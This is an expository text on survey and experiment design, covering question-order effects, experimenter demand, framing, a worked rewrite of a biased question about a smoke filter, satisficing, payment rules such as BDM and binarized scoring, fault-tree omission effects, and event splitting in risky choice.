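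Open questions are less useful than lists for finding out what matters to people. When asked what was most important in preparing children for life, 61.5% of respondents picked "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% gave a similar answer without the list. The list may have reminded people of something they already valued, or it may have suggested the idea to them. A designer can collect open answers in a first round, build the list from them, and leave a space for other answers.

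### How earlier questions change later answers

To answer a question about their attitudes, people have to interpret it, recall relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgment and fit that judgment to the available answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, argue that earlier questions can influence any of these steps.

Their clearest example concerns interpretation. They asked whether people favoured the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal before the United States Congress:

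| Earlier questions | In favour | Opposed | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several about inflation, just before | 27.5% | 17.5% | 55.0% |
| The same questions, scattered | 8.8% | 20.0% | 71.2% |
| Unrelated topics | 12.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

When a block of inflation questions came just before the question about the bill, people apparently took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. Tourangeau and Rasinski repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue, and the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue. It is therefore better to explain an unfamiliar proposal than to rely on its position in the questionnaire.

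Earlier questions can affect judgments of familiar subjects too. People are less likely to support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they have just considered it for a woman whose baby is likely to have a serious defect. The married woman's reason may look weaker by comparison. Pressure to be consistent can instead make answers more alike. In a study from around 1950, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States after saying whether communist countries should admit American ones. Klein and colleagues repeated the study with modern countries and found an effect of *d* = 0.30, but it was significant in only 36% of their samples. Many of those samples had around 100 people, so a small pilot study can easily miss an order effect of this size.

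When answering a question, people sometimes leave out what they have already said. In another study that Strack and Schwarz describe, students rated their happiness with dating and then with life in general. The two ratings correlated at .55 when the questions were on separate pages, but only at .16 when an introduction presented them as two questions about the same life. The students apparently took the second question to be about the rest of their lives, much as someone who has just answered "How is your wife?" will talk about the children when asked about the family.

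Putting unrelated questions between two related ones does not reliably stop the first from influencing answers to the second. In one experiment, when other questions came in between, people supported free speech more strongly after a question about the rights of a group they liked than after one about a group they disliked. When the question about free speech came immediately afterwards, the effect reversed. A better remedy is to tell respondents what to include, for example "Think about your life as a whole, including your relationship." In a German study, instructions to include or exclude the relationship produced the same patterns of answers as when respondents had to guess which was meant.

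The most important decision question should usually come before related attitude questions. If there is no reason to prefer either order, the designer can randomise it. The overall result then doesn't depend on a single order, but the order still influences each respondent's answers, so the analyst should compare the answers from the two orders before combining them.

### Hints about what the researcher wants

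An *experimenter demand effect* occurs when people guess what a study is meant to show and change their behaviour to fit. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) estimated how large such effects can be by creating them on purpose. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as investing money or splitting it with a stranger.

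Some participants read a weak hint, such as that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to invest more than they normally would. Others read the same hint with "less" instead of "more". The average difference between the two groups was only 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it could have been due to chance. When the hints were strong, participants read that they would "do us a favor" by giving more or less, and the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across the tasks.

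In a further experiment, the same people did a task first without a hint and then with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved in the opposite direction. Paying people according to their choices did not make them less responsive to hints, so payment does not reliably prevent this effect, at least at the low stakes of these experiments.

Most questionnaires give weaker hints than these, so the results are mildly reassuring. The first remedy is still to tell participants who is running the study and what the topic is, but not which result the researchers expect. Even a letterhead can affect answers. Strack and Schwarz describe an experiment in which people explaining mass murders paid more attention to the killer's personality when the questionnaire came from an "Institute for Personality Research", and more to social conditions when it came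 from an "Institute for Social Research". The participants were probably trying to give relevant answers more than to please the researchers.

When the designer cannot rule out hints, de Quidt and colleagues' method can show how much they might matter. Let a⁺ be the average answer of a group told that the researcher expects high answers, and a⁻ that of a group told to expect low ones. If these explicit hints are stronger than any hidden in the original questionnaire, the answer without any hint lies between a⁻ and a⁺. To find out whether a treatment has a real effect, the researcher gives both hints to people with and without the treatment:

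smallest plausible effect = a⁻(with treatment) − a⁺(without treatment)

largest plausible effect = a⁺(with treatment) − a⁻(without treatment)

De Quidt and colleagues applied this method to a dull keyboard task in which some people earned money for each point. With weak hints, payment raised effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With strong hints, the range widened to between 0.23 and 1.21. Both ranges exclude zero, so a wish to please could not explain the whole effect of payment. The method works only if the explicit hints are stronger than any unintended cues, which nobody can test directly. An interviewer facing the respondent and nodding at certain answers may well exert more pressure than a sentence on a screen.

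### Is any wording neutral?

Even after removing hints and explaining terms, a designer still has to choose which words to use, and an ordinary choice can affect the answers. *Should I Judge Safety or Danger?* (Stephensen, Schulze and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies in which 1,599 people with experience of skiing in avalanche terrain judged slopes shown in pictures. Those asked how safe a slope was judged it less safe than those asked how dangerous it was, and this made them less likely to say they would ski it.

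Skiers asked how safe a slope is judged it to be less safe, which is the opposite of what two common theories of framing suggest. One theory holds that a positive word brings positive thoughts to mind. The other holds that a speaker's choice of words reveals the speaker's opinion, so a person who asks how safe a slope is probably considers it fairly safe. Stephensen and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which the question directs attention. Skiers asked to judge safety look for evidence of safety, and when they find little, they conclude that the slope is not very safe. The researchers expected this to happen mainly when the risk was uncertain, but the effect also appeared on slopes that were clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

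A designer cannot tell from a word's tone which way it will push answers. The question "How safe or dangerous is this slope?" names both sides, but it still puts one first and presents the slope in terms of risk rather than the snow or the view. No wording is neutral in the sense of selecting nothing, because no description can include everything.

Neutrality between particular answers is a more modest aim, and researchers can test for it. Tversky and Kahneman compare alternative descriptions to views of two mountains from different places. Whichever mountain is nearer may look taller, but their heights do not change. If people prefer the same option under two opposed descriptions, the choice between those descriptions did not decide the result. Designers can write balanced versions, assign them at random and report the difference in answers. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the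 Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, a comment on the replication project, Monin and Oppenheimer similarly urge researchers to include several versions of their material, because a result from one version may not hold for others.

When balanced versions of a question produce different results, the researcher should report both figures rather than their average, as with conflicting choices and prices. Balanced versions test only the wording the designer thought to vary. Even if the "safe" and "dangerous" versions produce the same result, both may have left out the cost of a rescue.

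### Abstract tasks and real situations

Compatibility requires a question to resemble the real decision, but experimental economists often remove the real situation from their instructions. A study of bribery might be presented as a game in which "player A" can transfer tokens to "player B", because the word "bribe" implies that the act is wrong and hints at what the study is about. De Quidt and colleagues list abstract wording among the techniques researchers use partly or wholly to reduce demand effects. Aleksandr Alekseev, Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2017) argue, however, that context can help people understand the task.

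Changing a question's story sometimes makes little difference to the framing effect. Peters and Levin found a clear framing effect in three problems, about a disease, an investment and a wildfire. Describing outcomes as losses moved preferences by 1.13, 1.22 and 1.07 points respectively, so the effect was similar whether people, money or animals were at stake.

Context matters more when it tells people what a question means. Strack and Schwarz describe a study in which German students gave their opinion of a fictitious "educational contribution". Some had just estimated tuition fees in the United States and assumed that students would have to pay the contribution. Others had just estimated the grants that Swedish students receive, assumed that students would get the money, and liked the idea better. The question was not neutral even though it left the contribution unexplained, because the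 students inferred its meaning from the previous question. Abstract instructions carry the same risk, since a person puzzled by "player A" may privately decide that the game is about charity or business.

How much context to keep should depend on how the answers will be used. A questionnaire meant to predict a vote should use the ballot's wording, even if it is slanted, because voters will read the same words. An abstract task may be suitable for testing a general theory of choice, provided people can explain the task back correctly. For most other purposes, the designer can keep the facts people would have in the real situation, such as who pays and what happens next, and remove judgmental words. If it is still unclear whether to include context, a random half of the sample can get the abstract version.

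### Rewriting a biased question

Suppose a city will vote on making its power station fit a smoke filter. The filter would reduce hospital admissions for asthma from 400 to 300 a year and add $60 a year to each household's electricity bill (all figures are invented). After six questions about children's lungs, a draft survey asks:

> Our clean-air project hopes to show how much residents care. Should the council stop allowing the power station to poison the city, and save 100 people a year from hospital? How much extra would you pay each year: up to $100, $100 to $200, or more than $200?

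The designer can repair it in six steps:

1. **Delete the first sentence.** It tells people which answer would please the project. "The city will vote on a plan for the power station" gives the topic without the hope.
2. **Replace "stop allowing the power station to poison the city" with "require the power station to fit a smoke filter".** "Poison" condemns the station, and people may disagree about what "stop allowing" involves. The new words describe the act they will vote on.
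3. **Give both levels of admissions.** "Save 100 people" describes the plan only as a gain and leaves out the 300 who would still need treatment. With "about 300 a year instead of about 400", readers can see both the improvement and what remains.
4. **Replace the payment categories with the actual cost.** The categories suggest that $100 to $200 is a normal amount, and voters will not be choosing an amount anyway. If the cost were still unknown, the survey could ask how people would vote at one of several costs, assigned at random.
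5. **Describe the alternative as fully as the plan.** The draft does not say what happens if the plan fails, so people have to guess whether bills would rise regardless.
6. **Move the question ahead of the ones about children.** Otherwise people may answer mainly as parents.

The revised question reads:

> The city will vote on whether to require the power station to fit a smoke filter.
>
> **With the filter:** hospitals would admit about 300 people a year for asthma, and each household's electricity bill would rise by $60 a year.
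>
> **Without the filter:** hospitals would admit about 400 people a year for asthma, as they do now, and bills would not change.
>
> How would you vote? For the filter / Against the filter / I would not vote / I don't know

This version still mentions only some of the effects, including asthma and bills but leaving out soot, the view and jobs at the power station. The designer can add those effects for a random half of the sample and put the "without" paragraph first for half of each group. If 58% support the filter with the short description and 56% with the long one, the omissions probably matter little. If support falls to 45% with the long description, the council should see both figures and find out which of the added facts voters are likely to hear before they vote.

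## Reducing the mental work without losing information

Adding soot, the view and jobs to the question about the smoke filter makes it more complete but also gives people more to read, remember and weigh. Under the simplicity principle, the designer should remove unnecessary mental work. This is difficult because people may ignore part of a long question, but if it is shortened, they may not notice what has been left out.

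### How people cope with a question that is too hard

People who find a question too hard often answer it anyway. They may make mistakes working it out, round their answer, or fall back on a simple rule such as "take the cheaper plan". They may also settle for the first answer that seems acceptable. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick called this *satisficing*, a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. In weak satisficing, people interpret the question, search their memories, form a judgment and choose a response, but less carefully. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgment, and might agree with whatever the question states, favour keeping things as they are, or say "don't know".

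Each of these reactions leaves signs in the data. YouGov's *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?* mentions people who rush, fail attention checks or "straight-line", which means ticking the same option many times in a row. But most of the signs can also have an innocent cause:

| Reaction | Sign in the data | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | The same person answers a repeated question differently | The person has thought again |
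| Rounding | Answers pile up at numbers such as 10, 50 and 100 | The person has only a rough idea and reports it honestly |
| A simple rule | Answers follow one attribute and ignore changes in the others | The person cares about only that attribute |
| Satisficing | An option gets more votes when it comes first, or ratings are identical all down the page | The person really does rate every item the same |

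A simple rule is the easiest shortcut to miss because it makes people's answers look reliable. Someone who always chooses the cheaper plan will give the same answers next week and pass any test of consistency. To detect the rule, a designer can include a pair of plans in which the cheaper one saves each household $1 a year but sends 200 more people to hospital.

Satisficing can also make unrelated answers look related. *Satisficing*, an early report from the General Social Survey in the United States, found that this behavior can greatly distort correlations. Suppose people rate the importance of jobs and of clean air from 1 to 7, and the two ratings are unrelated. If one person in five instead ticks the same random number for both, and these numbers are distributed like everyone else's, the ratings will have a correlation of about 0.2. A council might then wrongly conclude that people who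 care about jobs also tend to care about clean air.

### Payment rules that people misread

Researchers often pay participants according to their answers, to give them a reason to answer carefully. For this to work, honest answers must earn the most money, and participants must be able to see that they do. Payment rules that make honesty the most profitable choice are often hard to understand.

One such rule is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, which Ariely and colleagues used for the unpleasant sounds. Suppose a woman has a card that she can exchange for $2, and the researcher asks for the lowest price she would accept for it. The researcher then draws a random offer. If the offer is above her price, she sells the card for the amount offered, not the price she stated. Otherwise she keeps the card and exchanges it for $2.

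Her best price is $2, because no other price can ever earn her more. If she says $3.50 and the offer is $3, she keeps a card worth $2 instead of getting $3. If she says $1 and the offer is $1.50, she sells the card for 50 cents less than it is worth.

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott tested the BDM method with a card worth $2. Researchers seldom know what an item is worth to a participant, but here they did, and the method still failed to measure that value accurately. They traced the error to participants who misunderstood the rule. Many seemed to treat the task as a first-price auction, in which a seller receives the price they ask for.

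Under that misreading, it makes sense to ask for more than $2. If every offer between $0 and $6 is equally likely, a seller who expects to receive her own price p expects to gain

(p − 2) × (6 − p)/6

over simply keeping the card. This is largest when p is $4. If the offers go up to $8, the best price under the same misreading is $5. A researcher who did not know the card's value would see that people ask for more when the range of offers is wider, and might report a framing effect. The published version, *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), concludes that researchers should not automatically treat choices as evidence of preferences, because mistakes can look like unusual preferences.

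Later experiments support the warning more than the explanation. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the results, but the misreading that explained them could not explain behavior in closely related tasks, so people may misunderstand the rule in several ways. Misunderstanding also does not explain every odd price. Sellers typically ask for more than buyers will pay for the same thing. *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary* studied this gap with a design that identified which participants had understood the payment rule. As its title indicates, the gap does not depend on people getting the rule wrong.

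### Paying for accurate beliefs

Rules that pay for honest probabilities are harder still. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular one, the *binarized scoring rule*. A computer selects a red urn or a blue urn, and the participant reports a probability q that it is red. The report determines the participant's chance of winning $8:

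if the urn is red: 1 − (1 − q)²

if the urn is blue: 1 − q²

Suppose a man knows that the chance of red is 80%. His overall chance of winning is 0.8 times the first figure plus 0.2 times the second:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
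| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report is best, but the participant loses only one percentage point, or 8 cents, on average by reporting 70% instead. Reporting 70% also looks attractive because he gives up 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue.

The researchers told participants the chance of red, so participants only had to repeat it. Everyone also read that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. Three groups of about 60 students differed in how much else they learned about the payment. The table gives the share of reports that differed from the stated chance.

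| Information about the payment | When the chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | When the chance was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chances for each possible report | 52.8% | 24.6% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 39.8% | 21.6% |
| No figures | 20.3% | 23.7% |

People who saw figures showing exactly how the rule rewarded honesty were less honest than those who were only told that it did. When the chances were uneven, 28.3% of their reports moved towards 50%, compared with 5.8% in the group without figures. A fourth group started without figures but learned its winning chances after each round. Its share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

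Not all of the false reports came from misunderstanding. Danz and colleagues estimated that about 38% of the first group's false reports for uneven chances came from the task itself, since people made them even when given no figures. About 25% came from trouble combining the two winning chances, which the calculator helped with, and the other 37% came from something else about the payment. Some participants may have understood the rule and preferred to play safe. One said that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. The economic theory behind the rule assumes that people care only about their overall chance of winning, but this participant apparently did not.

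The distortion can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues also repeated an experiment on gender and competition, in which participants chose whether to enter a tournament and estimated how they ranked against others. Men were more overconfident than women when participants saw no payment figures, which helped explain why more men entered, but the gap in confidence disappeared when the figures were shown. The surplus of 50% answers in surveys of beliefs may also come partly from people choosing 50% to protect their payment.

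Payment may still be useful. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which payment rules that reward honesty worked better than rules that don't, and both worked better than no payment. The easiest improvement is to tell people that an honest answer gives them the best chance of winning, and to offer the formula on request. Only one of the 60 people in the group without figures asked for it. This approach depends on people trusting the researcher. A designer who has to show the figures can first test them without asking about beliefs. Danz and colleagues did this by telling people the probability of red and asking them to choose from the pairs of winning chances. Most did not choose the best pair.

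### Attitudes to risk in a task without risk

If people misread payment rules, they may also misread the gambles. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea tested how far this could explain the usual pattern in attitudes to risk. People tend to pay more than the average payout for a 10% chance of $25 (an average of $2.50) and less than the average payout for a 90% chance ($22.50). With losses, the pattern reverses. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory explains this by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

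Oprea described each gamble as 100 boxes. For a 10% chance of $25, ten boxes contained $25 and the rest were empty, and the participant received the contents of one box at random. He then asked people to value a "mirror" of the gamble, which had the same boxes but paid the average of all 100, in this case exactly $2.50 with no risk. People overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the gambles, and those who did so most with one also tended to do so most with the other. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated object is worth.

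In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed the result to a confusing experiment. Simonsohn explains their argument on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions, which had only three answers each. Of all participants, 21% gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no comprehension errors, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

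Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can imitate prospect theory. Suppose 80 of 100 people value everything at its average result, and the other 20 mark a random amount between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The group's average prices are then:

10% chance of $25: 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50

90% chance of $25: 0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $20.50

The group seems to overvalue the small chance and undervalue the large one, although nobody in it has that attitude to risk. Shubatt and Yang's participants also tended to answer nearer the middle of the list when they could not tell where a bet belonged.

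Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people with no comprehension errors, the *average* valuation of the mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, and about 75% of individual errors went in that direction. Each person's errors on mirrors were also still linked to their errors on gambles. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, that errors fell sharply as participants went through them, and that one early mistake does not show that somebody was still confused later.

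The reply weakens the claim that three-quarters of the sample was confused, but it does not rule out careless answers. A few random answers can move an average without moving the median. On a list from $0 to $25, most random answers for a 10% chance will also be too high, so random answers alone would produce errors in the expected direction. People who are careless with mirrors are probably careless with gambles too. But the critics' best evidence comes from a quarter of the participants, who may differ from the rest in other ways besides understanding the instructions better.

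Both sides accept that errors in valuing a gamble can look like an attitude to risk, and that researchers have paid too little attention to this. They disagree mainly about how much such errors affected earlier and simpler experiments. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea also denies that his paper rejects prospect theory. He regards the theory as a description of behaviour that leaves open what causes it.

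If people pay an average of $4.50 for a 10% chance of $25, the price alone does not show that they like long shots. A questionnaire designer can ask a random half of the sample to value a riskless version of the gamble instead. If they also pay $4.50 for that, there is no evidence of a taste for risk. This comparison is imperfect because the riskless version is unusual and may confuse people more than the gamble does. A choice between $2.50 and the 10% chance is a useful second check, since random answers would split evenly and could not create a majority for the gamble.

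As with the auctioneer and the financial adviser, the reason people overvalue a long shot matters less for forecasting their choices than for advising them. Buyers will find real lottery tickets just as hard to value, so they are likely to make the same error. But a client who overvalues a long shot because the calculation is hard needs help with it.

### Ways to make a question easier

One way to reduce the work is *decomposition*, splitting a hard judgment into simple ones and combining the answers by formula, as in Gregory and colleagues' weighted sum for the air-quality plan. In *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978) reviewed about two decades of research and concluded that people are better at simple judgments than at combining many pieces of information.

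Much of the evidence comes from experiments with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 60 red chips and 40 blue, and another holds the reverse. The researcher picks a bag at random and draws chips from it, putting each one back. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 60/40 = 1.5, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After eight red chips and four blue, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%. People usually adjust their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. With decomposition, they would judge only how strongly each chip favours one bag, and a computer would multiply the answers.

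The method fails if people misjudge the parts. Someone who thinks that a red chip multiplies the odds by only 1.2 will get 1.2⁴, or about 2 to 1, however accurate the computer is. Fischer and colleagues describe an experiment by Lichtenstein and Feeney in which people had to use the locations where bombs fell to work out which of two targets was under attack. They apparently considered only the ratio of the distances to the targets. But if bombs scatter around a target in a bell-shaped pattern, with a typical error of 2 km in each direction, a bomb 1 km from one target and 2 km from the other favours the nearer one by about 1.5 to 1. At 2 km and 4 km, the ratio of distances is the same but the odds are about 4.5 to 1.

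Fischer and colleagues also admitted that nobody could say whether such aids had improved real decisions, or by how much. The effect was hard to measure because busy organisations would not run their decisions as experiments, good decisions sometimes turn out badly, and the most important problems occur only once. Decomposition suits questions where people understand the parts and the parts can be combined by arithmetic. It works poorly when people know the whole better than the parts, as with a food they have eaten for years.

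A less ambitious approach is *doing the arithmetic* for respondents. The calculator in the experiment by Danz and colleagues reduced false reports for uneven chances from 52.8% to 39.8%, though the difference could just about be due to chance. It helped mainly people who scored well on a test of careful reasoning, who presumably needed it least. Respondents are more likely to benefit from a finished result than from a tool they have to operate. For instance, a survey can state the yearly cost so that they don't have to multiply a monthly bill by twelve. But the designer has to choose which results to work out, and showing a number draws attention to it. Displaying the winning chances made people less honest, even though every figure was correct.

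*Practice and instruction* can correct misunderstandings, as the falling error rate in Oprea's training questions suggests, but they are less effective at changing how people judge. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. More than half of their odds were above 50 to 1, and their answers were often wrong. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration. They gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for only about a third of the questions, but just 83% of those answers were correct, whereas odds of 50 to 1 imply 98%.

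People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice, as some did when they were told their chances of winning after each round and their answers drifted from the truth. A practice item should therefore test one rule and have a single correct answer, such as "The random offer is $3 and you asked for $3.50. Do you sell?" People who get it wrong need an explanation and then a new item, because they could pass the same one by switching their answer. The analyst should record the errors and report the results with and without the people who made them.

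The last tool is to show fewer attributes. According to Fischer and colleagues, people base their decisions on a small number of items of information, so supplying large amounts of data is misguided. If respondents will use only three or four facts, the designer can select useful ones for them. The danger is that respondents may not realise that anything is missing.

### Causes that disappear with the diagram

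In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein measured the size of this danger using a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Their tree had six main branches for reasons a car might not start and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some people saw the whole tree, while others saw one of two versions with three of the six main branches missing. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the main categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

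If people noticed which failures were missing, they would count them under "all other problems". The table gives the students' average answers out of 100, as Slovic and colleagues report them.

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29 people) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
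| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "other" should have been* | | *46.8* | *61.1* |

People who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the branches missing from the first shortened tree. "Other" should therefore have risen by 39 points, but it rose by about 6. People assigned most of the missing failures to the causes still listed, so the battery's share grew from 26 to 43. In the other shortened tree, "other" rose by about 15 points instead of 53. A second study found the same thing, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely.

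Expertise helped only a little. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience did the same task, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the first shortened one. Their figure for "other" was 6.0 with the full tree and 21.5 with the shortened one, when it should have reached 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. That is slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other" and the students only 16%. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still failed to move more than half of the missing failures.

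Some participants may have reasonably inferred from the official-looking diagram that the researcher considered battery, fuel and engine the main causes, just as people infer from answer categories how much television is normal. Whether people forgot the ignition or assumed that it was unimportant, a designer cannot rely on an "other" box to make a short list complete.

The smoke-filter survey carries the same risk. If it mentions only asthma and bills, people may give those two effects the weight they would otherwise have given to soot, the view and jobs, and residents will look more concerned about asthma than they are. The safest facts to remove are those that are the same under every option. If the filter doesn't change the station's noise, a paragraph on noise only adds reading, and the survey can just say "the noise would stay the same". An effect that differs between the options should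 stay unless testing shows that people answer the same way without it.

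## Laying out the screen and ordering the problems

After choosing the words and facts, the designer has to arrange them on a screen. The smoke-filter survey could show the two plans side by side or one above the other, give asthma admissions as one figure or several, and start a slider at zero or in the middle. Some layout choices shift answers by more than 20 percentage points, even though the wording stays the same.

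### Outcomes side by side

Economists who study risky choice often put both options in one table, with a column for each *state of the world*, meaning each way that chance could turn out. In this example, a random number from 1 to 100 decides what the options pay:

| | 1–30 | 31–60 | 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| Option B | £8 | £8 | £0 |

The layout encourages people to compare the options within a column. Someone considering A can see that if the number is 45, they will get nothing, whereas B would have paid £8. *Regret theory* assumes that people anticipate this regret when they choose, and that one large difference bothers them more than several small ones with the same total.

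A researcher can also draw each option as a separate strip, divided only where its own payoff changes. A's strip has a line after 30 and B's has one after 60, so the payoffs no longer line up. *Actions versus Prospects* (Harless, 1992) compared the two displays. *Non-transitive Choice* (Humphrey, 1998) reports that the evidence of regret Harless found with tables disappeared with strips.

Regret can make choices go round in a circle. Suppose there is also an option C, which pays £4 for certain, and a woman values £4, £8 and £18 at 3, 5 and 9 units (invented figures). To give large differences extra weight, she squares the difference in each column before multiplying it by the probability:

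| Choice | In favour of the first option | In favour of the second option | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.3 × (9 − 5)² = 4.8 | 0.3 × (5 − 0)² = 7.5 | B |
| B or C | 0.6 × (5 − 3)² = 2.4 | 0.4 × (3 − 0)² = 3.6 | C |
| A or C | 0.3 × (9 − 3)² = 10.8 | 0.7 × (3 − 0)² = 6.3 | A |

She prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Without the squares, A would be worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 units and C would be worth 3, so she would take C in the last choice.

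Early experiments seemed to confirm that people compare outcomes in this way. Loomes (1988) reported new evidence for regret theory in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Prospects*. Starmer and Sugden (1989) found that changing which outcomes appeared side by side shifted choices in the direction the theory predicts.

### One outcome listed twice

The tables in these experiments also often differed in how many times they showed the same payoff. In the table above, B's £8 appears in two columns because A's payoff changes at 30. When B is paired with C, the table needs only two columns, and the £8 appears once. If people give more weight to an outcome they see twice, B will look better against A than against C. They may then choose B over A and C over B without thinking about regret.

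In an *event-splitting effect*, an outcome gains weight when the display divides it into several entries with smaller probabilities. If w(p) is the weight people give to an entry with probability p, splitting a 0.6 entry into two 0.3 entries has this effect when w(0.3) + w(0.3) is greater than w(0.6).

Starmer and Sugden's own results had supported regret theory. Four years later, in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects* (1993), they tested side-by-side effects and event splitting separately, and concluded that event splitting largely explained the apparent side-by-side effects in earlier experiments.

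A recent experiment shows how strong event splitting can be. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, had 400 people make 24 choices each, one of which counted for real money. One of their problems appeared in these two forms, among others:

| One entry for £6 | 1–40 | 41–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option | £0 | £6 |
| Riskier option | £10 | £0 |

| Two entries for £6 | 1–40 | 41–70 | 71–100 |
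|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option | £0 | £6 | £6 |
| Riskier option | £10 | £0 | £0 |

The safer option pays £6 with 60% probability in both tables, but 50.8% of people chose it with one entry and 72.5% with two. The share rose to 79.0% with three entries and 82.3% with four.

A simple rule can produce this pattern. Suppose people base half of an outcome's weight on its probability and half on its share of the columns. With one entry, the £6 outcome gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.55. The safer option is then worth 0.55 × £6 = £3.30 and the riskier one 0.45 × £10 = £4.50. With two entries, the weight rises to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.63, which makes the safer option worth £3.80 and the riskier one £3.67. Each further entry adds less, as it did in the experiment.

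Splitting the £6 also repeats the riskier option's £0, so people might dislike seeing two zeros. But splitting also raised the safer option's share from 48.8% to 71.5% in another problem, where the worst outcome was £2.

The position of the entries also mattered. In the £2 problem, moving the larger of the two entries to the far right reduced the safer option's share from 71.5% to 64.0%. In two other problems, moving an entry had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Guhling and Römeis suggest that people give more weight to what they read first, but they did not track eye movements, and most of their participants read from left to right.

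### What remains of the side-by-side effect

Event splitting does not fully explain these circular choices. Humphrey gave 80 people, mainly social science students, sets of three choices like those between A, B and C. In each set, between 7.5% and 17.5% of them made circular choices in the direction regret theory predicts, and at most 2.5% did so in the opposite direction. The predicted circle appeared even when each payoff had the same number of entries throughout, although in one set keeping that number constant reduced it from 17.5% to 7.5%. Humphrey concluded that regret combined with framing effects explained the data best. All his displays were strips, which counts against the idea that only tables produce these circles, but the dividing lines in some of the strips still lined up.

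Later experiments tested *salience theory*, which assumes that people give more weight to states in which the options' payoffs contrast sharply. Its supporters had applied it to a well-known inconsistency, the *Allais paradox*. Many people prefer 120 for certain to a gamble that pays 125 with a probability of 33%, 120 with 66% and nothing with 1%. If the researcher takes away a 66% chance of 120 from both options, many of them switch to the riskier one, preferring a 33% chance of 125 to a 34% chance of 120. According to salience theory, the switch should disappear when the table lines up the payoffs so that the shared 66% chance of 120 is easy to ignore.

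In earlier studies, how often the Allais pattern appeared depended on whether the payoffs were lined up, but lining them up also changed the number of columns. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, tested the two changes separately on 296 students in Beijing. For one group the number of columns varied as before, and for the other it was always five. Event splitting accounted for 34 percentage points of the difference in how often the Allais pattern appeared. Alignment alone had an average effect of about −1 point, indistinguishable from zero. However, its effect was 11 points in the predicted direction for one set of amounts and 14 points in the opposite direction for another.

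In *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), Loewenfeld and Zheng found that choices depended on how the payoffs lined up side by side, but in the opposite direction to what regret theory and salience theory predict. A minority of participants produced this pattern. A designer therefore cannot assume either that a side-by-side table makes people think about regret or that it has no effect.

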